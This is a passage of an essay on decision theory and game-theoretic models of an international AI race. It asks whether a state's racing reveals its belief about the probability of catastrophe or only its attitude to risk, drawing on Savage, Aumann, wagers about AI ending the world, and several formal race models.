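An optimist might reply that these obstacles are only practical. Governments also decide things like how much to spend on safety research or shelters, and perhaps enough of these decisions would reveal both beliefs and preferences. Work on insurance gives this view some support. In *Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences using Choice from Insurance Menus*, Starc, Ericson and colleagues (2016) say they can separate buyers' risk preferences from their level of risk using their choice of plan alone. The method needs no records of claims and does not assume that buyers know their true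 risks.

The best-known result in favour of the optimist is a 1954 theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which seemed to show how to infer people's beliefs from their choices. Someone who would rather have a $100 prize depend on rain tomorrow than on a particular horse winning a race presumably thinks rain is more likely. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among such options meet certain conditions, exactly one set of probabilities, together with a utility for each prize, represents those preferences.

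The inference works only if the prize is worth the same to the bettor whichever event occurs. Someone whose house leaks may have more use for $100 when it rains, and so may bet on rain even if they think it less likely than the horse winning. Economists call this problem state-dependent utility, where a "state" is a set of circumstances.

The economist Robert Aumann raised the difficulty in a letter to Savage, which the decision theorist Jacques Drèze later printed in a volume of his own essays (Aumann 1987, *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*). In Aumann's example, a Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. His friends offer him bets to learn what he thinks of her chances, but her death might change how much he values money.

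Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, works through four ways Mr Smith might react. In each case, Baccelli fixes Mr Smith's true belief and asks what we would infer from his bets using Savage's method.

| If his wife died, Mr Smith would | His belief that she will die | Inferred belief |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoy any sum of money half as much | 50% | 33% |
| Care about no sum of money | 50% | 0% |
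| Become more cautious about money | 50% | None, because his bets conflict |
| Prefer less money to more | 33% | None, because death appears less likely than an impossible event |

In the last two cases, an observer could detect a problem by seeing more bets. For the cautious husband, a prize received after his wife's death is worth the square root of its amount. Suppose he gives a 10 percent chance to some other event, in which she survives. He would rather bet on that event than on her death if the prize is $100, but he would rather bet on her death if the prize is $9. His apparent beliefs depend on the size of the prize, so the observer can tell that the method has failed.

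In the first two cases the husband's choices satisfy all of Savage's conditions, so no further bet would reveal the mistake. The husband who would enjoy money half as much after his wife's death gives her death a probability of one half. His choices reflect the probability of each outcome multiplied by the value of a dollar in it, which is one quarter for her death and one half for her survival. An observer who assumes that a dollar always has the same value concludes that he thinks survival twice as likely as death.

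The same ambiguity affects states. State A thinks the odds are 49 to 1 that it can race without catastrophe, which is a 2 percent risk. A twin of A could give the circumstances where control would fail ten times the odds, but care one-tenth as much about what it gains or loses in them. The twin would put the risk at 10 in 59, or about 17 percent, but make the same choices as A about racing, shelters and everything else that depends on whether control would fail. It might be a fatalistic government that expects its rival to cause the catastrophe nine times out of ten anyway, so that holding back would save it only a tenth as much.

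Baccelli concludes from the general form of this argument that we can infer very little about someone's beliefs without a further assumption about their utility. If they care what they receive when an event happens, we can infer that they give that event a probability above zero. We can't infer anything else, not even that they think one event more likely than another.

### Attempts to recover the belief

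Savage replied to Aumann that the prizes were badly described. In his view, Mr Smith is choosing among outcomes such as "$50 and the operation has failed", rather than among sums of money. Each prize then includes the circumstances in which he receives it, so its value can no longer change with them.

This reply preserves the theorem but makes some of its options impossible. Savage's method requires preferences among all assignments of prizes to circumstances, including one that gives Mr Smith "$50 and the operation has succeeded" when the operation fails. No government could face the equivalent option, in which it wins safely even though its AI has escaped control. Baccelli also objects that the reply rules out by definition something that plainly occurs, such as people's health affecting how much they value money.

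Beginning in 1961, Drèze took another route and studied people who can influence the events in question. Such influence can make beliefs harder to infer. An archer who is confident of hitting a target may still accept a bet that pays him $100 for missing, because he can miss on purpose. Drèze and later theorists included this influence in their theory and tried to use it as evidence of what people believe. Baccelli's main objection is that this can't help with Mr Smith, who has no influence over the operation. The objection is weaker for an AI race, because a government can affect the chance of losing control. But what the government spends on safety depends on whether it thinks the spending will work, so an observer has to infer that belief too.

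The economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed measuring the changing value of prizes directly, by asking Mr Smith to rank hypothetical lotteries. One might offer a 30 percent chance of "$50 and my wife has survived" and a 70 percent chance of "$80 and my wife has died". Since the probabilities are given, his answers depend only on how much he values each outcome. If his answers show that he would enjoy money half as much after her death, the observer can correct the products inferred from his real bets. Doubling the one quarter for her death makes it equal to the one half for her survival, so his true belief is that each is 50 percent likely.

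Baccelli thinks that any complete solution must go beyond actual choices in some such way. But hypothetical preferences are hard to interpret. Mr Smith has to compare a lottery in which his wife will probably live with one in which she will probably die, although no one can choose which of these to believe. Officials who answered similar questions about AI would risk nothing by answering and might have reasons to mislead. Still, the method shows that an observer who wants to infer a state's belief from its choices needs separate evidence about its preferences, which more choices of the same kind won't provide.

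Some theorists stop trying to separate probability from utility and work with their products instead. The products are enough to predict much of what people do, but as with the insurance data, one can't tell from them whether better information would change a decision.

### Betting on extinction

Human extinction resembles the case of the husband to whom no sum of money would matter. Suppose someone offers States A and B a billion dollars each if AI destroys humanity. Neither would pay anything for the offer, because no one would be left to spend the money. An observer who used Savage's method would therefore conclude that both states thought extinction impossible. But B puts the chance at 20 percent, and it would still pay nothing if it put the chance at 99 percent.

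An observer could use the Karni–Schmeidler questions to learn whether a state ignores the offer because it thinks extinction impossible or because it would have no use for money afterwards. In the second case, the answers would not reveal what probability the state assigns to extinction. A decision to race is more informative than this kind of bet because the choice affects whether the state survives, so racing shows at least that *p* is below *p*\*.

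Bets on disasters that people survive can pay out, but they may mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a collapse of employment made an extra dollar twice as valuable as before. Someone who gave the collapse a 20 percent chance would bet as if the chance were 33 percent.

One way to bet on extinction is to pay the pessimist in advance, so that a pessimist who is right can spend the money beforehand and never has to repay it. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan sent $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has long warned that it may kill everyone. Under the terms published in Caplan (2017), Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that does not share human aims has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth then.

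The bet still doesn't measure what either man believes. Suppose Yudkowsky cared only about the money and was certain to repay it if the world survived. Whether he should accept would depend on how likely he thought the end was, but also on how much he preferred money now to money later. If *d* is the yearly rate at which he discounts future money, after inflation, the bet is attractive when his probability that the world will end is above

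$$1-\frac{(1+d)^{13}}{2}.$$

| Yearly discount rate | Lowest probability of the end at which he should accept |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

Accepting Yudkowsky's side of the bet implies great pessimism only in a patient man, since an impatient one might accept without expecting the world to end. Caplan's side is no more informative. If he could earn 2 percent elsewhere, he should accept as long as he thought the chance of the world ending was below 35 percent. His calling Yudkowsky's fear "fanciful" is much better evidence of his belief than his stake is. He saw the bet as mainly about whether real interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent, the rate at which $100 doubles in thirteen years.

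In a comment on Caplan's post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since no one would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. If Yudkowsky could borrow $100 at 2 percent and repay it all in 2030, he would owe about $129 instead of $200, and the end of the world would cancel either debt. The ordinary loan would therefore be better for him however likely he thought the end was. If he could get such a loan, he must have had some motive other than money for betting instead.

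Yudkowsky explained in the same discussion that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan had won all of his. He asked Caplan to bet on the world's survival to "exploit" this record, and added that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view about the probability of the world ending. The small sum also suggests this, since someone who sincerely expected the world to end could have asked for much more than $100.

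Caplan, in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports that Greg Colbourn later accepted the same terms with a larger stake, receiving $250 now in return for $500 later, adjusted for inflation. Because Colbourn had less time before 2030, he was in effect borrowing at a higher interest rate than Yudkowsky. He could have been more pessimistic, or willing to pay more to make a point. In the discussion of a still larger wager, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, one participant who takes the danger seriously calls the signalling value of the bet "pretty important too". A pessimist who bets partly to send a signal would accept worse terms than his beliefs alone could justify, so anyone judging by the terms alone would overestimate his pessimism.

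## Where AI race models put beliefs and preferences

A state with a rival may race only because it fears being left behind, so its choice is even harder to interpret than that of a state deciding alone. Formal models of an AI race describe this pressure precisely. The modeler has to decide where the probability and severity of catastrophe each enter the model, and whether the players may differ in either. These decisions limit which explanations of racing the model can distinguish.

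The models use game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its main tool is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. Each paper uses its own notation, so some letters below mean different things in different models.

### Enmity and hidden capability

Later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), in which several teams compete to build the first AI and each chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down but make disaster less likely if that team wins. The model represents preferences through enmity, which measures how much a team minds a rival succeeding. At the highest level of enmity, a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. The model has no separate measure of how bad a disaster would be, so it can't represent a team that hates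 its rival but fears disaster far more. Every team also accepts the same rule for how the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster, so the teams can't disagree about how dangerous AI is.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager added private information in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). The competitors in their model differ in capability and may not know how capable the others are. A competitor can therefore be unsure who is ahead, which is different from being unsure how likely AI is to escape control.

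### A single number for danger

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the American policy research organisation RAND, reduces the race to one choice by each of two states. Without knowing the other's choice, each state either races, moving resources away from reducing risk, or holds back to a baseline pace. The first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the slower state comes first with probability *x*, less than a half. If either races, both lose *c* from their payoffs when AGI arrives, whichever of them builds it. This deduction represents the harm from loss of control, the misuse of AI to make weapons, and conflict between great powers.

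Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25. The table shows one state's expected payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | 40 − *c* |
| Race | 80 − *c* | 60 − *c* |

Racing against a rival that holds back gains 20 and costs *c*. Racing against a rival that races also gains 20, but it adds no cost, because both states will pay *c* anyway. If *c* is below 20, racing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, and game theorists call it dominant. In general, racing is dominant when

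$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > c.$$

The states are then in a prisoner's dilemma. Each races and expects 60 − *c*, although each would have expected 60 if neither had raced. If *c* is above 20, they are instead in a coordination game with two Nash equilibria, one in which both race and a better one in which both hold back.

The single number *c* combines the probability of catastrophe with the harm it would cause. One state might expect a 2 percent chance of a loss of 500, and another a 20 percent chance of a loss of 50. Both have a *c* of 10, so both race, and the model treats them identically. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay with adjustable sliders, instead lets readers enter their own probability of doom.

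The model also subtracts *c* from the payoffs instead of replacing them when a catastrophe occurs, so the winner still keeps its full prize. This assumption fits a severe accident better than extinction.

In Abraham and colleagues' model, both states have the same information and perceive the benefits and risks the same way. The possible extensions they list include differing perceptions and unequal payoffs.

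A second version of their model adds a belief about timing. Each state chooses a pace and keeps to it over many rounds until AGI arrives, earning returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose *c* is 15. Racing against a rival that holds back is then worth 5 more once AGI arrives, but holding back earns more in every round before that. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, an extra return of about 0.56 per round is enough to keep both states at the baseline pace. If the chance is 50 percent, the extra return has to be 5. A state that expects AGI soon may therefore race even if it has the same preferences and the same view of the danger as a state that holds back because it expects AGI much later.

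### Trading likelihood for severity

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses separate parameters for the likelihood and severity of catastrophe. The preprint models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that either race towards superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, and catastrophe is worth −*C*. *C* may be greater than 1, so a state can give catastrophe more weight than a safe win. Catastrophe can follow only if the winner has raced, and its probability is then 1 − *s*, which is 15 percent throughout the paper.

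When its rival pauses, the frontrunner does at least as well by pausing too if

$$(1-s)(1+C) \ge W(1-e^{-B})(1-P).$$

This rearranges the paper's condition. *P* is the frontrunner's chance of winning if both states pause. *B* is the race boost, and racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by *e*<sup>*B*</sup>. In the paper's first example, the boost raises an even chance of winning to 82 percent.

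The left side of the condition is the risk of catastrophe multiplied by how much worse catastrophe is than a safe win. On the right, (1 − *e*<sup>−*B*</sup>)(1 − *P*) is the share of the frontrunner's victories that it would have lost by pausing. The frontrunner therefore weighs the danger that racing adds to every victory against the winner's advantage in the victories that depend on racing.

Suppose the right side is 0.30. A state that puts the risk at 15 percent and *C* at 1 has 0.15 × 2 = 0.30 on the left. A state that puts the risk at 3 percent and *C* at 9 has 0.03 × 10 = 0.30. Both are just willing to pause, but would race if the winner's advantage were slightly larger. The first state thinks catastrophe is five times as likely as the second does, but considers it much less bad.

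This comparison holds *B* fixed, but in the paper *B* equals 1 − *s* divided by a measure of technological uncertainty, so a state that raced more carefully would also gain less speed. Holding *B* fixed makes sense for two states that would race in the same way and disagree only about how dangerous that is.

Because 1 − *s* is the catastrophe probability, dividing both sides by 1 + *C* gives the frontrunner's tolerance threshold:

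$$p^* = \frac{W(1-e^{-B})(1-P)}{1+C}.$$

It is 15 percent for the first state and 3 percent for the second. *C* is a matter of preference, but *P* and *B* are beliefs about who is ahead and how much speed racing adds. *W* combines both, since Roussel and colleagues include in it hostility between the states and how quickly a victory would turn into a military advantage. A state's threshold in a race therefore depends on several of its beliefs, but not on how likely it thinks catastrophe is.

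Two states can behave differently solely because of their positions in the race. Suppose both put *C* at 2 and the risk from racing at 15 percent, and the frontrunner would win 95 percent of the time if both paused. With the settings of the paper's first example, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. It does so because it has far more to gain from speed, although the two states agree on how likely and how severe a catastrophe would be. An observer might wrongly conclude that the laggard is less afraid of catastrophe.

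Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because states and the public perceive a rising *C*. They cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI poses risks to humanity. They also cite open letters from experts and the creation of AI safety institutes.

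But people can become more worried about extinction without coming to think it would be any worse. The polls are at least as likely to reflect a rising estimate of its probability, which the model fixes at 15 percent. This doesn't change the model's prediction, because raising either the probability or the severity of extinction makes pausing more attractive. It does make the explanation wrong, since the model treats a change in belief as a change in severity.

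Fixing the probability also hides how much experts disagree about it. Roussel and colleagues justify the 15 percent with a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. The rest, roughly half or more, thought the chance was lower.

One extension they suggest is to give each state its own belief about the cost of uncontrolled AI. They expect these differences, and how much each state knows about the other's belief, to affect whether a moratorium is rational. Because this extension still concerns beliefs about cost, the model would represent a state that thinks catastrophe unlikely in the same way as one that thinks it would be mild.

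### Equal restraint from unequal preferences

Polborn lets preferences differ and finds that competition conceals the difference. In his model, two or more competitors develop the same technology, and each decides how loosely to restrict it. Looser restrictions make a player's technology stronger in the contest for the prize. But if restrictions are looser than some critical level, which nobody knows in advance, they cause a catastrophe for everyone. All players have the same belief about where that level might lie. The probability of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses.

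The players value the prize differently, on a scale where catastrophe is −1 and surviving without the prize is 0. Yet in any pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning one in which no player chooses at random, they all choose equally tight restrictions. A player with tighter restrictions than its loosest rival can relax them slightly and improve its chance of winning. This doesn't add to the risk, which depends on the rival's choice, so the player keeps relaxing its restrictions until they match the rival's.

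Going beyond the shared level does add to the risk, which can stop the players from relaxing further. The player that values the prize most has the strongest reason to go beyond it, so a level of restraint can last only if it satisfies this most reckless player, regardless of how much the others value the prize.

Polborn works through a case in which the risk of catastrophe rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. There are two players, the more eager one values the prize at 0.1, and the stronger technology has a moderate advantage in the contest (*α* = 3 in Polborn's notation). In the safest equilibrium, the chance of catastrophe is 6.7 percent. If both players valued the prize at only 0.01, it would be 0.7 percent. A cautious player facing an eager rival copies the rival's restrictions, and so runs nine times the risk it would have run against a player like itself.

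If the two states behave alike, an observer can infer at most how much the more eager one wants the prize, and can't tell which one that is. Even this inference is doubtful, because there is always another equilibrium in which neither state shows any restraint. Once its rival has abandoned its restrictions, a cautious state gains nothing by keeping its own. Polborn follows an earlier argument that players would naturally settle on the safest equilibrium, and notes that they would reach it if they moved one after another.

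Polborn assumes that the players share a belief about the danger, but the argument for equal restraint doesn't require this. A pessimist with tighter restrictions than its rival still gains by catching up, unless it is certain that catastrophe will follow. The most reckless player might then be the most optimistic one. In the same example, a player that values the prize at 0.2 would push the risk up to 12 percent, and a player that values it at 0.1 but thinks each loosening is 44 percent less dangerous would choose the same restrictions.

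Preferences have a more visible effect on what players do if the dangerous activity is expensive. Polborn accepts that players who value the prize much less than their rivals may do less of it than the most eager player. Unlike loosening a regulation, which may cost nothing, building a leading AI system costs a great deal, so this exception could describe the AI race better than the main result does.

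### Racing because the rival will

In the RAND example, a state with a *c* above 20 prefers to do the same as its rival, whether that is racing or holding back, so its choice depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to race. If it puts that probability at *q*, racing adds (1 − *q*)*c* to its expected loss, because racing adds *c* only if the rival holds back. It therefore races when (1 − *q*)*c* is less than 20.

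| Cost of catastrophic risk, *c* | State races if it thinks its rival will race with a probability above |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0% (it always races) |
| 25 | 20% |
| 60 | 67% |
| 200 | 90% |

A state that is certain its rival will race will race too, however large *c* is. An observer who sees it race must now consider what the state expects its rival to do, as well as how likely and how severe it thinks catastrophe would be.

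This conclusion depends on the RAND assumption that one racing state imposes the full cost on both. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, only the winner's precautions matter. A state that pauses while its rival races may still win, and if it does, there is no catastrophe, so severity still has some influence on whether a state races. For two evenly matched states in the paper's first example, pausing is the better reply to a rival that pauses if *C* is above about 1.6, but to a rival that races only if *C* is above about 8.9. Between these values, for example at a *C* of 5, a state does whatever it expects its rival to do.

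Competition can also lead states to accept far more risk than they would on their own. In Polborn's model, a player that values the prize at 0.1 would accept at most a 9 percent chance of catastrophe in exchange for certain victory. When two such players compete and even a slight technological lead is likely to decide the contest (an *α* of 30), the safest equilibrium has a 42 percent chance of catastrophe. Each player would rather both were safe, but one that tightened its restrictions alone would lose the contest without reducing the danger. An observer who applied the formula for a single decision-maker would infer that both players thought the risk was below 9 percent, when both put it at 42 percent.

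### When the size of the catastrophe cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that the size of a shared catastrophe may have no effect on the decision to race. Two risk-neutral states compete to deploy AGI. In the simplest case, the first to deploy takes the whole prize, worth *V*, if the system is safe. Deployment costs *I*, and a catastrophe costs each state *D*. A state prefers to deploy first when

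$$(1-p)V - pD - I > -pD.$$

The right side is the state's expected payoff if its rival deploys instead, in which case the state gets no prize and faces the same chance of the same catastrophe. The term *pD* appears on both sides and cancels, so the state deploys when *V* exceeds *I*/(1 − *p*). If *I* is 10 and the catastrophe probability is 20 percent, it deploys once AGI is worth more than 12.5, whether *D* is 100 or a million.

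A state with no rival would have to take *D* into account. If *D* were 100, it would wait until AGI was worth 37.5, the point at which deployment breaks even. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region", because a competing state deploys there even though it expects a net loss. If *D* is 1,000, the region extends to 262.5. A worse catastrophe therefore lowers a competing state's expected payoff from deploying but doesn't delay deployment.

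In Tan's race, the severity of a catastrophe cancels out of a state's decision to deploy AGI, but its probability cancels only in part. If the chance of catastrophe rises from 20 to 50 percent, AGI must be worth 20 instead of 12.5 before a state will deploy it, because the state is less likely to get that value. New evidence about the likelihood of catastrophe could therefore still delay deployment, even though becoming convinced that it would be terrible could not.

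Four assumptions produce this result:

- If one state waits, the other deploys.
- The rival's system is exactly as likely to cause catastrophe as the state's own.
- Catastrophe is equally bad for both states.
- Each state compares deploying first with being second at a single moment.

The last assumption leaves out the possibility that both states gain from waiting, since safety research in Tan's model steadily lowers the risk over time. If one state's delay made its rival more likely to delay, or to deploy a safer system later, *D* would stay in the calculation. Tan replies to the RAND result in a similar way, arguing that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race has begun, when a rival might still hold back. Once the rival is certain to race, *c* drops out of the RAND comparison just as *D* drops out of Tan's.

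Tan also relaxes the second assumption by letting each state believe that its own system is safer. *D* then affects the decision again, but now a higher *D* encourages deployment. Suppose a state puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent for its own system and 25 percent for its rival's. If *D* is 100, it deploys once AGI is worth 6.25, half the earlier figure. If *D* is 1,000, it would deploy even a worthless AGI to stop its rival from going first. Fear of catastrophe now makes the state deploy sooner, so an observer would be wrong to attribute its haste to indifference.

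### How high risk can stop a race

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) conclude instead that a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. The players are two firms, although Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. At any time, each firm can set its development speed anywhere from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, which is less than the full speed of 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within the limit that safety research has reached. Beyond that limit, disaster may strike at any moment, and the risk either grows or stays the same as the firm moves further past the limit.

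A disaster ends both firms' profits and does them no other harm, so its severity is the value of the profits they lose. That value depends partly on patience, because a patient firm gives more weight to distant profits. The firms are equally patient and hold the same view of the risk, and can differ only in how far they have advanced.

Fudenberg and Koh first consider Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm's strategy depends only on the firms' current capabilities and the progress of safety research, and is a best reply to its rival's strategy from every position. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster at which racing from the safety limit would be worth as much as it is under the actual risk.

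| Effective hazard | Permanent racing an equilibrium? | Pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Yes | No, not permanently from a tie at the safety limit |
| Between the two limits | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | No | Yes |

Pacing means that when firms are level with each other and with safety research, they advance only as fast as that research does. If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1.

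Above the upper limit, the leading firm gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never slows. As long as the leader keeps to the safety limit and the rival remains behind, neither firm faces any risk. This safe period is worth more to the leader than the part of its lead that it gives up. At an effective hazard of 0.9, slowing down earns the leader slightly less than racing on. In one example with a rival that always races, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing on.

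In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race between firms, the leader can prevent a catastrophe for as long as its rival is behind. In Tan's model, a state that waits can't prevent one, because its rival deploys at once. Tan's model is the better guide if the danger lies in a single deployment that either state could make now, while Fudenberg and Koh's fits better if the danger grows as capabilities advance faster than safety research.

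Even in Fudenberg and Koh's model, high risk doesn't guarantee restraint from every starting point. A leader already far beyond the safety limit may keep racing, because safety research would take too long to catch up. Whether high risk leads to restraint also depends on what counts as an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh extend their result to strategies that respond to the whole history of the race, provided that each firm's plan remains its best reply at every later point. They drop that requirement in a variant where firms see each other's progress only after a delay, and joint racing is then an equilibrium at any level of risk.

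Between the two limits, firms may race or pace with the same beliefs about disaster and the same preferences. Only their expectations of each other differ between the two cases. Greater patience and greater risk both favour pacing, so a firm that slows down may have become more alarmed or merely more patient.

Market structure can change behaviour in similar ways. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spreading a fixed pool of resources over more firms increases the share devoted to speed and raises the probability of doom if AGI arrives. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in the model, but whether it raises or lowers that probability depends on the market's size.

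Polborn's earlier model has the opposite result for the number of competitors. Danger is greatest with two competitors, as long as no player values the prize more than it fears catastrophe, because with more competitors a small gain in strength is less likely to beat all the others. In either model, a new competitor can change how much risk everyone takes even if their beliefs and preferences stay the same.

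### A race between states that disagree

Only Tan's extension, in which each state thinks its own system is safer, clearly lets rivals disagree about the danger of the same AI. The RAND example suggests how other disagreements might affect a race. Suppose both states think they would lose 100 in a catastrophe, but one puts its probability at 10 percent and the other at 40 percent. The first has a *c* of 10 and races whatever its rival does. The second has a *c* of 40 and would hold back if its rival did, but if it knows the first state's view, it expects the first to race and so races too.

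The two states then act the same way, even though the second's estimate of the danger is four times the first's. The first state's low estimate determines the outcome, and the second state's choice shows only what it expects the first to do.

If neither state knows the other's view, two alarmed states can end up racing because each mistakes the other for an optimist. Suppose both have a *c* of 40. Each would hold back if it were confident that the other would too, but each races if it thinks the other is more likely than not to race.

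## How to tell a difference in belief from a difference in attitude

To learn what a state believes, an observer needs a choice that the state's preferences cannot influence. This could be a choice between two gambles, one of which the state must take. The first is the race itself, which ends in a safe win if control holds and in catastrophe if it fails. The second has the same two outcomes, but a random device determines which one occurs, and everyone knows that the chance of catastrophe is exactly 10 percent.

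### The known-odds test

A state that maximises expected utility prefers the race when

$$(1-p)\,u(W)+p\,u(C) > 0.9\,u(W)+0.1\,u(C),$$

which simplifies to

$$(0.1-p)\,[u(W)-u(C)] > 0.$$

A safe win is better than catastrophe, so the bracket is positive, and the state chooses the race exactly when *p* is below 10 percent. How much better the win is doesn't affect the choice. The value of restraint doesn't affect it either, because restraint is not one of the options.

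State A, which races because it puts the risk at 2 percent, would choose the race again, while State B, which races despite putting the risk at 20 percent, would choose the device. Changing the device's setting narrows down each state's belief further. B would choose the device at 15 percent but the race at 25 percent, so it must put the risk of racing between those figures.

A second comparison measures each state's tolerance for risk by asking it to choose between the device and restraint. Both states face the same odds in this comparison, so only their preferences can explain a difference in their choices.

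| Choice offered | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Race or restraint | Race | Race |
| Race or known 10% risk | Race | Known 10% risk |
| Known 10% risk or restraint | Restraint | Known 10% risk |

The test also works on states that weight probabilities in Buchak's way. It can distinguish the cautious state that believes the risk is 20 percent from the expected-utility maximiser that believes it is 36 percent, although both value racing at 0.64. If the device has a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, the cautious state, which squares the chance of success, values the device at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and chooses to race. The expected-utility maximiser values the device at 0.70 and chooses it over racing.

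The test works only if each outcome is worth the same to the state whichever gamble produces it. State A's fatalistic twin puts the risk at 17 percent but behaves like A, because it expects its rival to cause a catastrophe anyway in most cases where its own control would fail. If the device removed only the danger from the twin's own AI, the twin would still choose the race, and an observer would wrongly conclude that it thought the risk was below 10 percent. If the device also guaranteed that the rival would cause no catastrophe, the twin would choose the device and reveal its belief. The device must also give the state the same chance as the race does of losing to a rival that wins safely. Otherwise the state might choose whichever gamble offered the better odds of winning.

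Dislike of unknown odds, which O'Neill distinguishes from dislike of risk, is harder to remove. A state that thinks 8 percent is the most likely figure, but finds anything up to 12 percent credible, might choose the device just because its odds are known. Experimenters can usually detect this by also offering the opposite bet, since someone who prefers the known odds on both sides must dislike the uncertainty itself. That test can't be used here because the opposite bet would have to deliver a safe win if control failed, which is impossible.

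No state will ever face this choice, because nobody can give a government victory in AI or credibly promise to destroy humanity if a device lands the wrong way. A researcher could put the choice to officials as a hypothetical question. Their answers might help a government understand its own policy, but a rival would have little reason to trust them.

### Forecasts, stakes, spending and research

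One substitute is to compare a government's private forecast with the limit it says it will accept, but governments have reasons to misreport both. If they were honest, State A would report a forecast of 2 percent and a limit of 5 percent, and State B would report 20 percent and 60 percent. A government that wants its rival to slow down gains by exaggerating the danger, and one that wants to keep investors and allies calm gains by playing it down. A government may also claim a high limit so that its rival backs off first, or a low one to look responsible at home.

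Secret forecasts are better evidence because they have a smaller audience. But the leader may ignore the agency that wrote the forecast, and the agency may have skewed it to protect its budget. A limit set after the forecast may only have been chosen to fit a decision already made. Comparing the forecast and the limit with the state's conduct exposes some falsehoods, since a state that races after stating a forecast of 20 percent and a limit of 5 percent can't have meant both. The comparison wouldn't expose B if B claimed A's numbers.

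Behaviour is harder to fake. Suppose the prize shrinks while the danger stays the same, perhaps because the market for advanced AI turns out smaller than expected. If the advantage of a safe win over restraint falls to a third of what it was, A's threshold falls from 5 percent to 1.7 percent, and A stops racing. B's threshold falls from 60 percent to 33 percent, and B keeps racing because restraint is still so much worse for it than a safe win. An observer who assumed that the more frightened state would drop out first would mistake A for that state.

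Making restraint more attractive can have the opposite effect. If the prize stayed the same and restraint became worth 0.97 to both states, B would stop but A would not. So the observer has to know which stake has changed, and by how much for each state. The risk must also stay fixed. A rival that offers generous terms for a pause may reveal that it is frightened or losing, and either could change what a state believes.

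Spending on safety should rise with *p*. A programme that halved the risk would add 0.01 to the value of racing for A and 0.10 for B, so if both valued money alike, B would pay ten times as much. But A would pay as much as B if it put ten times the monetary value on its stakes. The same holds for spending on containment, such as cutting AI systems off from outside networks so that a failure does less damage. Emergency plans are different because they help only survivors. If B expects a catastrophe to kill everyone, it will build no shelters, even if it thinks catastrophe is very likely. Shelters are therefore better evidence of the kind of disaster a government expects than of how likely it thinks disaster is.

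A government may also fund safety work to reassure voters or make its products more reliable, and it can relabel existing research as safety research. Low spending is just as ambiguous, because a government may see no danger, or may see great danger but think nothing will help.

Willingness to pay for information looks more promising, because people rarely pay to investigate a danger they consider negligible. Suppose a perfect study would reveal in advance whether control was going to fail. A state that now plans to race would hold back if it learned that control would fail, so with probability *p* the study would replace catastrophe with restraint. On the scale where catastrophe is 0, the study is worth *p* × *u*(*S*), which is 0.019 for A and 0.08 for B.

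A conclusive study would be worth about four times as much to B as to A, but that doesn't reveal B's belief, because a state that put the risk at 10 percent and valued restraint at 0.80 would also value the study at 0.08. Real studies are inconclusive, and an inconclusive study can be worth more to A than to B. Suppose a study has a 10 percent chance of raising A's estimate to 11 percent, and otherwise lowers it to 1 percent. It is worth 0.006 to A, because A would hold back if its estimate rose to 11 percent. Another study is equally likely to move B's estimate to 5 percent or 35 percent. That study is worth nothing to B, because B would race either way, even though its current estimate of the risk is ten times A's.

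A government that refuses to fund research may be alarmed but have already made up its mind, or it may fear that an alarming result would leak and help its opponents at home. A government may also fund research for reasons other than fear, since studying dangerous systems often teaches people how to build better ones.

### Perceived risk in four countries

Psychologists can ask about risk and preference separately, as Weber and Hsee, in *Cross-cultural Differences in Risk Perception*, did in 1998. They treated the price someone will pay for a risky investment as its value to that person minus a deduction for risk:

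$$\text{price} = V - bR.$$

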